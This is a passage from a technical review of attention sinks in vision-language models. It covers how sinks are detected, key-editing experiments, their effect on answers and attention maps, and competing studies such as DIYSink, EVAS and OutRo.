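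Here $k_j$ is the key of image token *j*, $k_t$ is the key of the text sink, and $\bar{k}$ is the average key of all image tokens. The result is 1 if the two keys differ from the average in the same direction, 0 if the directions are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Subtracting the average removes any offset the image keys share.

The researchers compared how well six properties detect sinks. They scored each property by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sink ranks above a randomly chosen non-sink image token. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the mean and minimum AUC over the seven models that have sinks.

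| Property used to detect sinks | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Large hidden-state norm | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Small value norm | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Small key norm | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Similar logits from every question token | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Cosine with the text sink's key | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Centred cosine with the text sink's key | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Only the centred cosine works in every family. The hidden-state norm is nearly perfect in Pixtral and in the models built on the language model Qwen3, but it drops to 0.25 in Gemma-4-E2B, where sinks usually have shorter hidden states than other tokens. In the models that have sinks outside the Gemma-4 family, the median centred cosine of the sinks is between 0.95 and 1.00, while the values for the queried object and the other image tokens are near 0.

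When only a handful of 3,300 tokens are sinks, an AUC of 0.99 still means that about 33 other tokens outscore a sink on average. The researchers therefore also measured the share of the *k* top-scoring tokens that were sinks in an image with *k* sinks. For the centred cosine, this share was 95% or more in the Qwen3-based models and Pixtral, but only 61%, 18% and 7% in the three Gemma-4 models.

Zhang and colleagues tested the overall norm rather than the sink-dimension score that Kang and colleagues used, and the two can disagree. In a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, a vector with a score of 20 is only about 5% longer than usual if its other dimensions are ordinary, and one with a score of 50 is only about 60% longer. The norm fails in Gemma-4, where the sinks have norms within a factor of two of the median, but some of those sinks could still pass Kang and colleagues' threshold.

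### Removing and creating sinks

A property that identifies sinks may not cause them. To test whether it does, the researchers edited keys at the peak layer of the four sink-bearing models outside the Gemma-4 family, using 20 V\* images. Every layer in these models uses full attention, so a token can attend to all earlier tokens.

Let $\hat{u}$ be the text sink's key scaled to length 1. The researchers subtracted the component along $\hat{u}$ from each image key that was aligned with it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the edited tokens' share of the attention within the image fell from 68% to zero. Subtracting the component along a random direction instead reduced the share only to 66%. The result was the same in Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-8B.

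The reverse test replaced the keys of eight random image tokens with the text sink's key. These tokens had received almost no attention before the change, but afterwards they received between 91% and 97% of the attention within the image. In the three Qwen3-based models, random keys of the same length attracted at most 9%.

In Pixtral, subtracting the component only halved the sink's share, from 49% to 25%, and eight random keys attracted 64%. This is because Pixtral's image keys generally point away from the text sink's key, so a key with no component along $\hat{u}$ still attracts more attention than the others. For example, suppose this component adds 2 to the logit of one sink and −6 to the logits of 999 other image tokens, and nothing else differs. The sink's weight is then $e^8 \approx 2981$ times that of an ordinary token, so it gets 75% of the attention within the image. Removing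 the sink's component still leaves it with $e^6 \approx 403$ times the ordinary weight, or 29% of the attention. Changing the component's contribution to −6, the same as for the other tokens, cuts the share to 0.1%.

The researchers' final key edit therefore moves the component to the median over all image keys:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left( k_j \cdot \hat{u} - \mathrm{median}_i \, (k_i \cdot \hat{u}) \right) \hat{u}$$

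With the median as the target, the Pixtral sink's share of attention fell to zero, and the random keys received 1%. The edit applies to image tokens with a centred cosine above 0.5 and leaves queries and values unchanged. It skips any layer where more than 2% of image tokens pass that threshold, because the alignment there belongs to the whole image.

Twenty images is a small sample, but effects this large in four models make the causal claim convincing. The reverse test has a narrower weakness because it copies the whole key, not just its direction. In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) changed only the component along the text sink's key in individual image and question tokens. They used four other VLMs, from the LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3 families. On average, amplifying a positive component raised the attention a token received, and amplifying a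 negative one lowered it. Copying the text sink's key to another token in the prompt greatly increased attention to that token, while copying the sink's value made almost no difference.

A similar pattern appears in text-only models. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that some uninformative tokens in Qwen language models become sinks only in the middle layers, around the depth where the first token's sink is weakest. Feed-forward blocks in those layers turn the hidden states of these tokens towards that of the first token. Visual sinks in the Qwen3-based VLMs also appear about halfway through the network.

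### What happens to the answers

Dengjia Zhang and colleagues next applied the key edit at every layer and compared each model's output with and without it. They measured the change in the model's probabilities for its first answer token with the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. These are the V\* results for the four sink-bearing models with full attention:

| Model | Text sink's share of the question's attention | Accuracy | Answers unchanged | KL |
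|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.57 → 0.67 | 73% → 73% | 99% | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.54 → 0.68 | 73% → 73% | 98% | 0.003 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.44 → 0.65 | 71% → 68% | 94% | 0.001 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.40 → 0.51 | 50% → 50% | 97% | 0.002 |

The text sink gained between 0.10 and 0.21 of the question's attention, and the queried object gained none. On HR-Bench, a benchmark of very large photographs, accuracy in these four models changed by at most one point. The effect didn't build up during longer answers in InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, where the KL divergence stayed at a few thousandths over reasoning traces of up to 192 tokens.

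Attention returns to the text sink partly because of how the edit works. At a given layer, the edit changes only the keys of the visual sinks, so softmax scales up all the other tokens in a head by the same factor. A head that gives 0.60 of its attention to the text sink, 0.30 to visual sinks and 0.001 to the queried object would, after the edit, give about 0.86 to the text sink and 0.0014 to the object. The edit therefore could not have favoured the object over the text sink. The result does establish that visual sinks occur in heads where the text sink already dominates and the object receives almost no attention.

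Measurements of individual heads support this view. At the peak layer, heads that give about 80% of their image attention to sinks give the queried object about a tenth of what it would get if that attention were spread evenly over the image. Heads that give sinks less than half of their image attention give the object 10 to 30 times its even share. The heads with strong sinks are mostly not the ones that attend strongly to the object, so their sinks are not diverting attention from it.

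Forcing the sinks' attention onto the rest of the image raised attention on the object but did not raise accuracy. It also changed the output more than the key edit did, with a KL divergence between 0.01 and 0.09. Moving attention from a visual sink to other patches affects the model more than moving it to the text sink, which has close to no effect.

In the models with full attention, a visual sink's value vector is less than a tenth as long as the median image token's, and it points in a similar direction to the text sink's value vector (a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8). The two kinds of sink therefore add similar vectors to the current token. Leaving out the visual sinks' contribution barely changes the direction of a head's output.

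Su and colleagues use the term "implicit attention bias" for the view that sinks add a near-constant term to the output. They cite an experiment in which GPT-2 models trained with an explicit learned bias in their attention did not form sinks or massive activations. The term sinks add can be substantial, since at the peak layers of the four VLMs, the text sink's contribution is 38% to 66% as large as the whole attention output.

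The unchanged accuracy is more credible because accuracy on these benchmarks does fall when an edit damages a model. Qwen3-VL-2B, a smaller model with only weak visual sinks, lost 7 points on V\* and 13 to 14 on HR-Bench when the researchers edited every layer. In layer 2, weakly aligned tokens passed the threshold, and moving them to the median created a new sink with nearly 1,000 times the even share of attention. When the researchers edited only the upper three quarters of the layers, V\* accuracy returned to 65%, compared with 66% in a second run of the unedited model.

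The researchers also tried deleting the sinks. They ranked the image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B by attention and kept only the top quarter in the later layers. That quarter includes the sinks when the ranking uses the original attention map, but not when it uses the edited one. Accuracy was 73% either way. But deleting three quarters of the image tokens also changed no answers, so this test could easily miss a modest contribution from the sinks.

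Two features of the experiments weaken the evidence that the model does not use visual sinks. In the Qwen3-based models, the sinks appear halfway through the network, so the edit cannot undo what those patches passed to other tokens earlier. The benchmarks also do not measure hallucination, and their questions are multiple-choice and mostly concern small details. A background patch that held a summary of the whole scene would seldom help the model identify the colour of a distant sign, for example.

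None of the ten models is a LLaVA model, although Kang and colleagues based most of their analysis on LLaVA-1.5. In the one LLaVA-1.5 example where Fan and colleagues removed the visual sinks, nearly all the attention went to text sinks, which fits the idle-bias view. Zhu and colleagues found that 96% of image keys in LLaVA-1.5-7B have a negative component along the text sink's key, much as in Pixtral, so the key edit would need the median as its target in LLaVA-1.5-7B. It is still unknown whether the visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5 are the image tokens whose keys align with the text sink.

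### The exception: Gemma-4

Most layers in Gemma-4 use a sliding window, in which a token attends only to the latest 512 or 1,024 tokens, depending on the size of the model. A V\* image takes up about 1,080 tokens, so in these layers the question's tokens cannot attend to the text sink, which comes before the image. At the peak layer, which is a sliding-window layer in all three Gemma-4 models, visual sinks receive 63% to 81% of the attention within the image. In the few layers with full attention, no image token receives a large share.

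Zhang and colleagues tested whether the image tokens substitute for the missing text sink by shrinking the images to 261 tokens, so that the whole prompt fitted into the window. In these layers, the image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, while the share going to the text before the image rose from 0% to 37–49%. Attention to the strongest image token fell by at least two thirds.

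This supports only part of the explanation. The attention spread across the earlier text, and little of it went to the text sink. In two of the three models, the strongest image token also kept about the same share of the attention within the image, so the concentration on a few patches did not depend on the text being out of reach. The smaller pictures were also coarser, which could have affected the result.

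Gemma-4's visual sinks also have values of ordinary size. At the peak layer, their contribution is 1.0 to 1.2 times as large as the whole attention output (it can exceed the whole because other contributions partly cancel it). Without it, the output points in a very different direction, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.67 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.02 in Gemma-4-E2B. The researchers conclude that Gemma-4 reads its image sinks. The measurement shows that these layers depend on the sinks, but not that the sinks carry information about the particular picture, since a large constant would have the same effect. Replacing the sinks' values with their average over many pictures, as Mingjie Sun and colleagues did with registers, would distinguish a constant effect from picture-specific information.

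The key edit provides weaker evidence. In Gemma-4-12B, it raised the KL on V\* to 0.53, over 100 times the figure for any of the four models in the table above, and lowered accuracy from 68% to 65%. But it hardly removed the sinks. The largest share of attention held by one image token fell only from 0.15 to 0.13, because many of the tokens that pass the threshold in Gemma-4 are not sinks. The change in output may come from those non-sink tokens. On the 4K version of HR-Bench, the same model's KL was only 0.002, and the researchers have not explained the difference.

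### Misleading attention maps

Even if visual sinks make little difference to the model, they can mislead people and programs that use attention maps to see which part of an image the model relied on. In the four models with sinks and full attention, the most-attended image token, averaged over the layers examined, almost never lay on the queried object. After the key edit, it did in 16% to 72% of images. The object had not gained attention, but the sinks no longer outranked it. In another example, from *Hawkeye*, an early version of the fine-tuned model seemed to spread attention more widely over the image, but the effect disappeared once the researchers separated out the sinks.

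Dengjia Zhang and colleagues measured the practical cost with a method that lets the model look at part of the picture again:

1. A separate pass over the prompt produces an attention map from two middle layers, with or without the key edit.
2. The method selects the window with the most attention, a third of the picture's width and height.
3. The model begins to reason about the question. When it first becomes uncertain about its next token, the method cuts the window out of the original picture and inserts it into the reasoning as a second image.

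The model generates the answer in a pass with unedited keys, so the edit affects only the choice of crop. In Qwen3-VL-8B, crops chosen from the raw map missed the queried object in 78% of cases, and crops from the cleaned map missed it in 10%. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the rates were 92% and 11%. In InternVL3-8B, which has almost no visual sinks, the rate was 9% with either map.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Over 28 combinations of model and benchmark, crops from the cleaned map raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 points, and crops from the raw map by 2.9. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, the gains were 3.7 and 2.1 points, a difference of three questions out of 191. Better crops matter more when the model first receives the image at reduced resolution. On the 8K version of HR-Bench, the same model gained 4.4 points with the cleaned map and 2.0 with the raw one. The researchers did not compare their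 method with inserting a crop every time or at a random step, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether waiting for uncertainty helps.

Blanking out the most-attended tokens is simpler than editing keys, but it works less well. In Qwen3-VL-8B, after blanking out every token with more than 100 times an even share of attention, the most-attended remaining token was on the object in 20% of images, averaged over the upper half of the layers. With the key edit, the figure was 45%. In InternVL3-8B, where the most-attended tokens usually are the object, blanking them out lowered the figure from 62% to 50%.

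## The view that visual sinks carry information the model uses

Some layers of Gemma-4 depend on what visual sinks add to the output, though that contribution could be the same for every picture. Three papers argue more generally that sinks help, but they use "sink" for different things. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies high-norm tokens from the vision encoder. *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* (Xiaofeng Zhang, Yihao Quan and colleagues, 2025) studies image tokens that receive more than a small amount of attention in the first layers of the language model. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) studies a text sink.

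### Encoder sinks as summaries of the image

Luo and colleagues count an image token as a sink if its norm in the encoder is above a threshold. For the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the threshold is 100. Most tokens in that encoder have norms below 60, and only three to five per image exceed 100. These are the outlier tokens that Darcet and colleagues found in vision transformers, used here as input to a language model.

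Inside the language model, these encoder sinks have very large values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263. The visual sinks that Kang and colleagues identified have large values in the same dimensions as the text sink instead, so the two methods mostly pick out different tokens. Luo and colleagues found that the attention from output tokens averaged 1.13% to an encoder sink, 1.27% to one of Kang and colleagues' sinks, and 0.15% to any other image token.

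To find out what encoder sinks contain, the researchers passed each image token through the language model with attention to the image tokens blocked, and recorded the words the model predicted from it. They used 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people. The encoder sinks mostly produced words for the main object, while other tokens did so far less often. This method is more informative than an ordinary probe because it decodes the tokens with the language model's own weights, although the model never processes image tokens in isolation in normal use.

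They also trained linear probes on the encoder's output, using 4,000 COCO images for training and 1,000 for testing. One probe received the average of an image's sinks, and the other received the average of five random non-sink tokens. These are the accuracies for CLIP:

| What the probe had to identify | Chance | Non-sink tokens | Encoder sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the main object (10 classes) | 10.0% | 51.2% | 86.5% |
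| Brightness of the picture (4 levels) | 25.0% | 36.1% | 65.3% |
| Number of objects (1 to 4) | 25.0% | 44.7% | 55.5% |
| Quadrant containing the object | 25.0% | 29.5% | 31.0% |

The pattern was similar for SigLIP, another encoder. Encoder sinks hold good information about what is in the picture but poor information about where it is, which fits the idea that they summarize the image. The comparison slightly favors the sinks, because five random non-sink patches can easily miss the object. An average over all the non-sink tokens would have been a stronger baseline. Still, reaching 86.5% with a handful of tokens is strong evidence that they hold information about the image as a whole.

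### DIYSink

If encoder sinks hold a summary, they should help with questions about the whole image but help little with questions about details. Luo and colleagues tested this by giving the language model only the encoder sinks, about 0.5% of the image tokens. On MathVista, a benchmark of math problems with pictures, LLaVA-7B's score rose from 25.3 to 32.0 in algebra and from 20.9 to 30.1 in geometry. Its score on MME's questions about the position of objects fell from 133 to 55.

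They then built DIYSink, a way of training a VLM to treat the two kinds of token differently:

1. Two separate projectors convert the encoder's output, one for sinks and one for all other tokens. Each is first trained with only its own kind of token, because a single projector may handle such different vectors badly.
2. The language model is then trained on both kinds together, with the sinks placed before the rest of the image. Attention is causal, so this lets every later image token attend to them.
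3. When the model answers a question, a selector decides how much to use each kind.

The selector has two versions. In the first, the model itself classifies the input. It uses only sinks for questions about the whole of a simple or symbolic image, only non-sink tokens for questions about a detail in a photograph, and both otherwise. In the second, a small network takes the question as input and multiplies the two kinds of token by separate weights. For LLaVA-7B, the average weights were 1.50 for sinks and 0.50 for other tokens on geometry questions, compared with 0.74 and 1.26 on questions about artworks.

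The table shows scores without DIYSink and with its weighting version. Luo and colleagues classify GQA and TextVQA (questions about text in photographs) as local tasks, and mathematical reasoning as a global one.

| Model | GQA | TextVQA | MathVista algebra | MathVista geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-0.5B (Qwen2) | 58.0 → 57.8 | 47.3 → 47.4 | 22.4 → 25.3 | 20.9 → 23.0 |
| TinyLLaVA-3B (Phi-2) | 51.1 → 59.8 | 41.2 → 50.8 | 23.5 → 28.1 | 19.7 → 26.8 |
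| TinyLLaVA-3B (Qwen2.5) | 62.5 → 63.6 | 58.4 → 60.7 | 37.0 → 41.6 | 38.1 → 43.1 |
| LLaVA-7B (Vicuna) | 62.7 → 62.5 | 58.8 → 58.2 | 25.3 → 22.8 | 20.9 → 18.8 |

The three small models improved on mathematics, as the hypothesis predicts. LLaVA-7B got worse at both algebra and geometry, and its overall change across benchmarks was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). With the self-classifying selector, its mathematics scores stayed about the same.

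The largest gains in the table are also on local tasks, where sinks would not be expected to help most. The Phi-2 model gained nearly nine points on GQA and nearly ten on TextVQA. It scored 60.0 and 47.5 on these tasks when it received only non-sink tokens, so most of the gain does not need the sinks. With separate projectors but the sinks at the end of the image, the same model scored only 49.8 on GQA, against 60.0 with the sinks in front. Either the position of the sinks has a large effect or training runs of this model vary a lot, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

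In another control, a 0.5-billion-parameter model used a single projector twice as deep. Its average on four general benchmarks rose from 49.6 to 50.2, about the same as with DIYSink (50.0 and 50.3 for the two selectors). On MathVista it scored 25.1, below DIYSink's 26.0 and 26.9. The advantage specific to DIYSink is therefore small and seems to be in mathematics.

Moving encoder sinks to the front also helps slightly without training, raising MathVista scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points in six released VLMs. Luo and colleagues tested four of the models on MME and MathVista and found statistically significant gains in three.

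### Is the information used?

The probes don't show whether a model relies on this information. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) removed LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder sinks before they reached the language model. The average benchmark score went from 52.7 to 52.8. Scores stayed at 58.7 on general questions and 61.1 on hallucination tests, and fell from 54.0 to 53.8 on tasks that depend heavily on vision.

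Luo and colleagues report similar results. Their LLaVA-7B with separate projectors did at most slightly worse in mathematics without the sinks than with all tokens, scoring 21.8 instead of 23.4 on geometry and 23.8 instead of 26.7 on algebra. It did slightly better without the sinks on questions about position and on code reasoning.

Fan, Tong and colleagues go further and argue that encoder sinks hold almost no information about the particular image. They averaged the encoder sinks within each of 1,000 images, and the averages were nearly identical across images, with cosine similarities above 0.99. But the sinks could still carry useful information. Suppose each average is the sum of a constant vector of length 10 and an image-specific vector of length 1, and that the constant vector and the image-specific vectors are all at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between two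 images' averages is then 100/101, or about 0.99, yet a linear probe can ignore the constant vector and read the image-specific one. The same tokens can therefore have both high similarity across images and an 86.5% probe accuracy.

Most likely, the information is redundant. The other 570 or so tokens also show the cat, so the model can identify it without the summary. Redundancy would also explain why a model can do well on some questions with the sinks alone and lose almost no performance when they are removed.

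But the results with sinks alone are less convincing than they look. Luo and colleagues did not test the model with no image tokens, or with a few random ones. Without those controls, it is unclear whether the model got its answers from the sinks or did better because it relied on the text. Some of the scores are also close to chance. The score for each MME subtask is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images for which both yes-or-no questions were answered correctly. Always answering "yes" scores 50, and random guessing averages 75. LLaVA-7B's code reasoning score rose from 42.5 to 65 with sinks alone, but both scores are below the average for random guessing.

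High attention to encoder sinks does not prove that the model uses their information either. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, studied Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which takes video and sound as well as text. From layer 31 of 36, attention to the video rises sharply because a few video tokens act as sinks, with massive activations in the same dimensions as the text sink. Blocking all attention from the last token to the video in those layers left accuracy unchanged at 42.24%. Blocking attention from every text token to both the video and the sound gave 42.52%. The model had already moved what it needed into the question's tokens in the middle layers. These are not encoder sinks in Luo and colleagues' sense, but they clearly show that a model can attend strongly to visual tokens in layers where it no longer uses them.

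A better test would replace each encoder sink with its average over many images, as Mingjie Sun and colleagues did with registers. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) used this kind of replacement on the tokens that covered an object, which greatly impaired the model's ability to identify it. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found in three VLMs that this did far more damage than replacing the same number of random tokens. The information the model uses about an object is thus mainly in the object's own patches. Both studies tested the models on individual objects, though, and a summary of the image would matter more for questions about the whole scene.

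### Dense attention in the first layers

Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues define sinks by attention alone. In a given head, an image token is a sink if the average attention it receives from later tokens exceeds a threshold β, usually 0.0015 or 0.002. A head is "dense" if at least 15% of the image tokens are sinks, or at least 87 of the 576 in LLaVA-1.5. Most dense heads are in the first two layers.

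This threshold is very low. If a head spread all its attention evenly over the image, each of the 576 tokens would receive about 0.0017. A dense head therefore spreads its attention over much of the image, whereas in other studies, attention to sinks is concentrated on a few patches. Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues say that dense heads help the model keep a "global perspective".

When LLaVA-1.5-7B described 5,000 COCO images, hallucinated words tended to come with fewer dense heads in the first two layers. This is only a correlation, and the word's position could contribute to it. The average is taken over all later tokens, so it can shift as the caption grows, and hallucinations may also be more common late in a caption.

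The researchers then tried to reduce hallucination by making every head dense. Their method, Enhancing Vision Attention Sinks (EVAS), needs no training and works within a single early layer:

1. For each of the 32 heads, count the image tokens whose average attention exceeds β.
2. Choose the head with the highest count.
3. Copy its entire attention map to the other 31 heads.

Each head keeps its own value vectors, so the heads still pass on different information, but they all take it from the same places. The best setting for LLaVA-1.5-7B was layer 2 with β = 0.002. The table gives results for five of the nine models tested:

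| Model | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.0 → 36.4 | 13.8 → 9.9 | 84.9 → 85.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 42.6 → 34.3 | 14.4 → 10.2 | 86.5 → 87.5 |
| InternVL | 45.8 → 32.4 | 12.9 → 9.0 | 86.4 → 87.8 |
| Shikra | 55.8 → 47.9 | 15.4 → 13.7 | 82.5 → 83.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 25.0 → 23.1 | 7.3 → 6.2 | 86.6 → 87.4 |

EVAS's gains on CHAIR are much larger than those Kang and colleagues report for VAR, and its gains on POPE are about as small. When Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues ran VAR on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it scored 52.4 on CHAIR-s (lower is better), no better than the unmodified model's 51.0 in the same comparison. VAR slightly beat EVAS on POPE, 86.0 to 85.7.

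Part of the CHAIR gain comes from captions mentioning fewer objects. As the researchers copied the map to more heads in layer 2, from 4 up to all 32, CHAIR-s fell from 50.8 to 36.4. The share of real objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 78.1% to 73.9%, though caption length hardly changed. CHAIR-i, which allows for the number of objects mentioned, improved from 14.4 to 9.9, so the captions also became more accurate.

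It is less clear that density itself helps. Copying the attention map of the second- or third-densest head in layer 2 also lowered CHAIR-s, though by less (to 42.4 and 44.2). The paper doesn't test a randomly chosen head or a sparse one. Making all heads in a layer attend alike is a drastic change that might make captions more cautious whichever head supplies the map. The benchmark is also noisy at this scale. With EVAS in the last layer, CHAIR-s varied between 47.0 and 53.0 depending on the threshold.

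EVAS and VAR can both spread attention more widely over the image, although EVAS is described as strengthening sinks and VAR as taking attention from them. EVAS copies a head that already attends widely, and VAR moves attention from a few heavily attended tokens to the rest. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the massive activations that Kang and colleagues use to identify sinks do not appear until layer 2, so EVAS acts where those sinks have barely formed, and its success is not evidence that they help.

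### A text sink that shapes every output

Yoo and colleagues studied models that take video, sound and text, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni. They defined a sink by its massive activations, using Mingjie Sun and colleagues' criterion, which picks out a single token near the start of the prompt. They rejected Kang and colleagues' sink-dimension score because, in the 7-billion-parameter model, it marked 25% to 33% of all tokens as sinks, including tokens showing the object in question.

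Yoo and colleagues call what this sink adds to other tokens a shared bias, and argue that it is useful. When they removed the sink by setting the largest dimension of its key to zero, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 61.3% on one video benchmark and from 54.1% to 48.6% on another. They also found that a head that gives most of its attention to the sink can still be useful. Removing one such head, with a sink share of 0.76, raised the score on AVHBench, a test of audio-visual hallucination, by 1.4%, but removing another, with a share of 0.78, lowered it by 3.9%.

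They turned this into a method called OutRo, whose main step strengthens the shared bias. If *o* is the output of a head at a non-sink token and $\bar{v}$ is the sink's value vector, the new output is

$$\hat{o} = o + \gamma\, g\, \frac{o \cdot \bar{v}}{\lVert \bar{v} \rVert^2}\, \bar{v}$$

scaled back to the length of *o*. The strength γ is fixed for each model. The gate *g* is zero if *o* points away from the sink's value and approaches 1 as the two align, so the method amplifies a component that is already there. A second step lets the sink attend to the whole input, including later tokens, in one early layer.

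OutRo raised AVHBench accuracy from 71.6% to 73.8% in the 7-billion-parameter model, but most of its other gains were below one percentage point. Its first step alone, tested with five random seeds, raised accuracy in six of eight comparisons, often by about as much as accuracy varied between seeds. The direction of the turn clearly matters, since the 3-billion-parameter model scored 40.2% on OmniBench unmodified, 40.9% with a turn towards the sink's value, and 36.4% with a turn towards a random video token's value.

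The sink cannot carry information about the video, because it comes before the video in a causal model and its hidden state cannot depend on what follows. When Yoo and colleagues let it attend to the whole input, its outputs remained nearly identical and accuracy rose by at most 0.25 points. Their results fit the idle-bias view of the text sink, except that a constant bias can still affect how well the model answers.

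### Different objects under one name

| Work | What counts as a sink | Typical number |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Image token with a high norm in the encoder | 3–5 per image |
| Kang and colleagues | Image token with massive activations in the language model's sink dimensions | A few per image |
| Dengjia Zhang and colleagues | Image token with at least 100 times an even share of attention | 1–5 per image in models with strong sinks |
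| Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues | Image token with about an even share of attention or more in one head | 87 or more in a dense head |
| Yoo and colleagues | Any token with massive activations in the language model | 1, in the text |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating different kinds of sinks as one. Encoder sinks could hold a summary of the image even if the visual sinks that Kang and colleagues masked add almost nothing. Dengjia Zhang and colleagues' attention threshold could pick out either kind, but the sinks they found in models with full attention behaved like copies of the text sink.

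Both Luo and colleagues and Fan, Tong and colleagues examined high-norm CLIP tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but they disagree about whether these tokens describe the particular image and how much attention the language model gives them. The probe results favour Luo and colleagues' view that the tokens do describe the image. The removal tests favour Fan, Tong and colleagues' view that an ordinary VLM doesn't need that information, at least outside mathematics. DIYSink suggests that training can help small models use it somewhat better.

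## Where visual sinks come from

Much of the disagreement over visual sinks depends on whether they are all the same kind. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that sinks that look alike on an attention map can result from different computations. Researchers have proposed three origins for visual sinks. The vision encoder could pass on its high-norm tokens, the language model could turn ordinary image tokens into sinks, or the position encoding could favour some image tokens over others.

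### Encoder sinks and language-model sinks

*When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B into three groups. Encoder sinks have a value of at least 60 in dimension 650 of the CLIP layer that feeds the projector. Language-model sinks are below 60 there but later reach at least 20 in one of the language model's sink dimensions. All other image tokens are ordinary. On average over 300 images, 2.6 of the 576 tokens were encoder sinks and, from layer 2 of the language model onwards, about 7 were language-model sinks.

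The projector spreads the encoder's massive activations in dimension 650 over many dimensions, because it mixes the channels and, unlike a transformer layer, replaces its input instead of adding to it. Encoder sinks therefore enter the language model as vectors with unusually large norms, but without massive activations in the language model's sink dimensions. Language-model sinks enter with ordinary norms, and an early feed-forward block then writes massive activations into the same dimensions as in the text sink.

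Researchers disagree about whether the language model attends to encoder sinks. Choi and colleagues found that both kinds of sink receive far more attention per token than ordinary tokens. Fan, Tong and colleagues state that the language model largely does not attend to encoder sinks. The two groups may have studied partly different tokens, because Fan, Tong and colleagues selected encoder sinks by their norm in CLIP's last layer, one layer after the one Choi and colleagues used. Choi and colleagues' finding is more convincing because they measured the attention directly.

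Choi and colleagues attribute this attention to the tokens' large norms, but norm alone can't explain it. The language model rescales every hidden state before computing keys, so a vector with the same direction and ten times the norm produces the same key. An encoder sink must also point in a direction whose key matches the queries. Its large norm could help preserve that direction, because each layer adds a comparatively small vector.

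The two kinds of sink are harder to separate in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which combines the SigLIP encoder with the Qwen2-7B language model. In an example from Choi and colleagues, the tokens that later became language-model sinks already had raised values in two dimensions of the encoder's output. These tokens entered the language model with norms between those of encoder sinks and ordinary tokens. By layer 4, both kinds of sink had massive activations in the language model's sink dimension. So in this model, an encoder sink can also become a sink through the language model's own mechanism.

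### Do the two kinds work differently?

Choi and colleagues trained linear probes on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. In the early and middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probes recovered more about the number, size, colour and shape of the objects from both kinds of sink than from five random ordinary tokens. Language-model sinks kept this information even after they developed the same massive activations as the text sink.

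To find out whether the model uses the information, the researchers multiplied the keys of encoder sinks by a number ρ and the keys of all other image tokens by 1 − ρ. A token's logit then becomes

$$s'_{ij} = g_j \, s_{ij}, \qquad g_j = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{for encoder sinks} \\ 1-\rho & \text{for other image tokens} \\ 1 & \text{for text} \end{cases}$$

Choi and colleagues changed one layer at a time, tried 11 values of ρ from 0 to 1, and reported the best score for each type of question on MMStar, a broad benchmark of image understanding. Fine-grained perception improved by 2.1 to 6.5 points, depending on the layers edited. Coarse perception fell by 1.9 to 4.3 points even at the best value of ρ. Logical reasoning improved by 7.1 points with an edit in layers 4 to 7, but got slightly worse with edits in most later layers. They conclude that sinks help models perceive the whole scene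 but can hinder the perception of details.

The experiment supports this conclusion only weakly. The researchers chose ρ on the same questions they used for scoring, which inflates the gains, and each type has only about 250 questions. None of the 11 settings matches the unmodified model, which would need a factor of 1 for both groups. Shrinking a key also doesn't always reduce attention. If a logit is −4, halving the key raises it to −2 and multiplies the token's weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4, before normalization. Negative logits are common, since *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) finds that the average dot product of queries and keys is negative in language models of this type.

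Comparing the edit with deletion suggests that this problem is real. At ρ = 0, the edit changes only the keys of the two or three encoder sinks, yet coarse perception fell by at least 1.9 points in every layer reported. When Fan, Tong and colleagues deleted the encoder sinks, the overall MMStar score fell only from 33.5 to 33.2. The overall score could miss a loss in one category, but setting a key to zero is clearly not the same as removing the token.

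Choi and colleagues also trained a small network to choose ρ for each input. At layer 10, the best single layer, the network raised scores by 0.7 points on MMStar and by 2.1 on CVBench, which tests counting and spatial judgement. Separating language-model sinks from the rest instead gave gains of 1.1 points on MMStar and 1.8 on CVBench. In the search over fixed values, giving language-model sinks their own factor added only 0.2 points on average. The two kinds of sink form differently, but these results give little reason to think they have different functions.

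### How a language-model sink forms

Fan, Tong and colleagues found that language-model sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B begin to act as sinks only after layer 2. When these tokens enter the language model, they have ordinary norms but already point in nearly the same direction from one image to the next, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. They also differ from encoder sinks at this stage. The closest entry in the language model's vocabulary is the fragment "jav" for language-model sinks and "igh" for encoder sinks.

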